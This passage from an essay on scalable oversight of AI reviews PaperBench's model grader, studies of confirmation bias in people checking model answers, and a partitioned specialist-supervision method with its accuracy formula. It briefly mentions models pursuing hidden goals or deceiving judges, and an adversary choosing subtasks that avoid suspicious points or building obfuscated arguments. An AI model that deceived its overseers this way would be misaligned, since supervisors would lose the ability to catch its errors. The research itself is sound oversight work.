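Grading hundreds of leaves by hand takes an expert many hours, so PaperBench uses a language model as the grader. PaperBench compared the model's grades with those of human experts on a set of attempted reproductions. The best grader scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and would be 1 if every grade matched. This is accurate enough to compare agents without expert graders, but a fair number of leaves are still graded wrongly. Random errors partly cancel in an average over 400 leaves, but a consistent tendency to accept code that merely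 looks right would inflate the average.

A rubric can also miss faults that nobody anticipated. If test data leaks into the training data and no leaf checks for this, the attempt loses no marks. Researchers who have published a paper know what a successful reproduction looks like and can say which details matter. Nobody has that knowledge for new research or an untried transit plan, so someone would have to write the rubric without knowing the answer, which is the difficulty Ought's participants faced.

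### Checking an answer can increase belief in it

Splitting an answer gives a person more places to look for mistakes, but also more material that seems to support the answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this risk with simple kinds of assistance in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and someone who evaluates a capable model will often start by believing that it is right.

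The first of the two studies had 192 participants and used questions with two possible answers, chosen to be hard for people without specialist knowledge. A 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. Participants could discuss each question with the model, and half first read its arguments for both answers.

Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy where the model was wrong. A supervisor might accept that trade-off, since her job is to catch errors.

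In the second study, participants researched the model's long answers online. One group also received structured guidance from the model on how to check its claims, similar to a ready-made list of subtasks. The guidance gave no overall advantage either. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

Anyone who accepted all the model's answers in the first study would have scored 75%, so a method of oversight has to do better than that to be worth using. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an experiment with more encouraging results by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This may be partly because harder questions led to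 longer conversations, but the pattern suggests that people answered what they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. The advantage of doing this will shrink as models become able to answer more of the questions that people can.

### Specialists who only rule things out

Some questions can't be split into parts that one person could judge, because the answer depends on several specialities at once. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) divide the supervision by speciality instead of dividing the question. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease.

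Suppose that each question has *K* possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For every question, the system picks one specialist at random and asks whether the answer lies in her field. If she says yes, she has identified the right answer. If she says no, she has ruled out one option, and the model is wrong if it chose that one.

Avoiding a ruled-out option is much easier than being right, so the raw score needs a correction. If *q* is the share of these questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is

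*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

If there are four options and a model avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. A model that guesses at random avoids it 75% of the time, and the formula correctly gives 25%.

Ruling out one option provides less information than naming the right one, so the method needs more answers. To be as precise as *n* full answers, it needs

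(1 + (*K* − 2) / *A*) × *n*

answers of the "not my field" kind. At 70% accuracy, that means about 386 of them to match 100 full answers when there are four options, and about 1,240 when there are ten. This may still be practical if many specialists can rule things out quickly and nobody can give the full answer.

An error of one percentage point in *q* shifts the estimated accuracy by three points when there are four options and by nine when there are ten. The formula also holds only if specialists are selected at random. If the system sent a patient with chest pain to a cardiologist, as a hospital normally would, the ruled-out options would no longer be a random sample of the wrong ones.

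Yin and colleagues tested the approach on finance and medical benchmarks and found that it could evaluate models without the full answers. They also used the estimates as a training signal for AI agents, whose performance improved. The method is limited to questions with a fixed list of answers that divide neatly between fields, and it is best suited to estimating how often a model is right. For a single question, a specialist can reject the model's answer if it lies in her field, but her "no" is weak evidence about an answer outside it.

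### Which tests resemble the supervision problem

A test of supervision is most demanding when the judge couldn't have answered the question herself and someone competent is trying to mislead her. The researchers also need to know the right answer so they can tell whether she succeeded.

| Study | Did someone try to mislead the judge? | How the researchers knew the answer | Beyond the judges' own ability? |
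|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Some transcripts showed deceptive models, but the helper was cooperative | Answer keys and records of what the models had done | Often |
| Shi and colleagues | Same | Answer keys and labels, some of them debatable | Sometimes |
| Wen and colleagues | No | Contest problems with checkable solutions | Often for the non-experts, less so for the experts |
| PaperBench | No | Experts' grades | No, for the experts who checked the grader |
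| Recchia and colleagues | No, the model was only sometimes wrong | Answer keys | Mostly |
| Yin and colleagues | No | Benchmark answers | Yes, for any one specialist, by design |

None of these studies let a strong adversary choose the subtasks. In some of the transcripts, models pursued hidden goals, but a different model with no reason to hide anything split the question for the judge. The experts in Ought's film-review study argued for false claims, but they were employees following instructions. An adversary could choose subtasks that never raise the suspicious point, as GPT-5-mini did by accident, or build an obfuscated argument whose flaw neither side can find.

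Researchers can more easily arrange questions beyond the judges' ability, because they can give members of the public problems that only experts can solve. The smaller test by Xu and colleagues used 11 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Neither the unaided majority nor the model got any of them right. With subtasks, the majority answered two correctly, one about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the other about the permeability of textiles. In both cases, splitting the question gave people something specific to look up.
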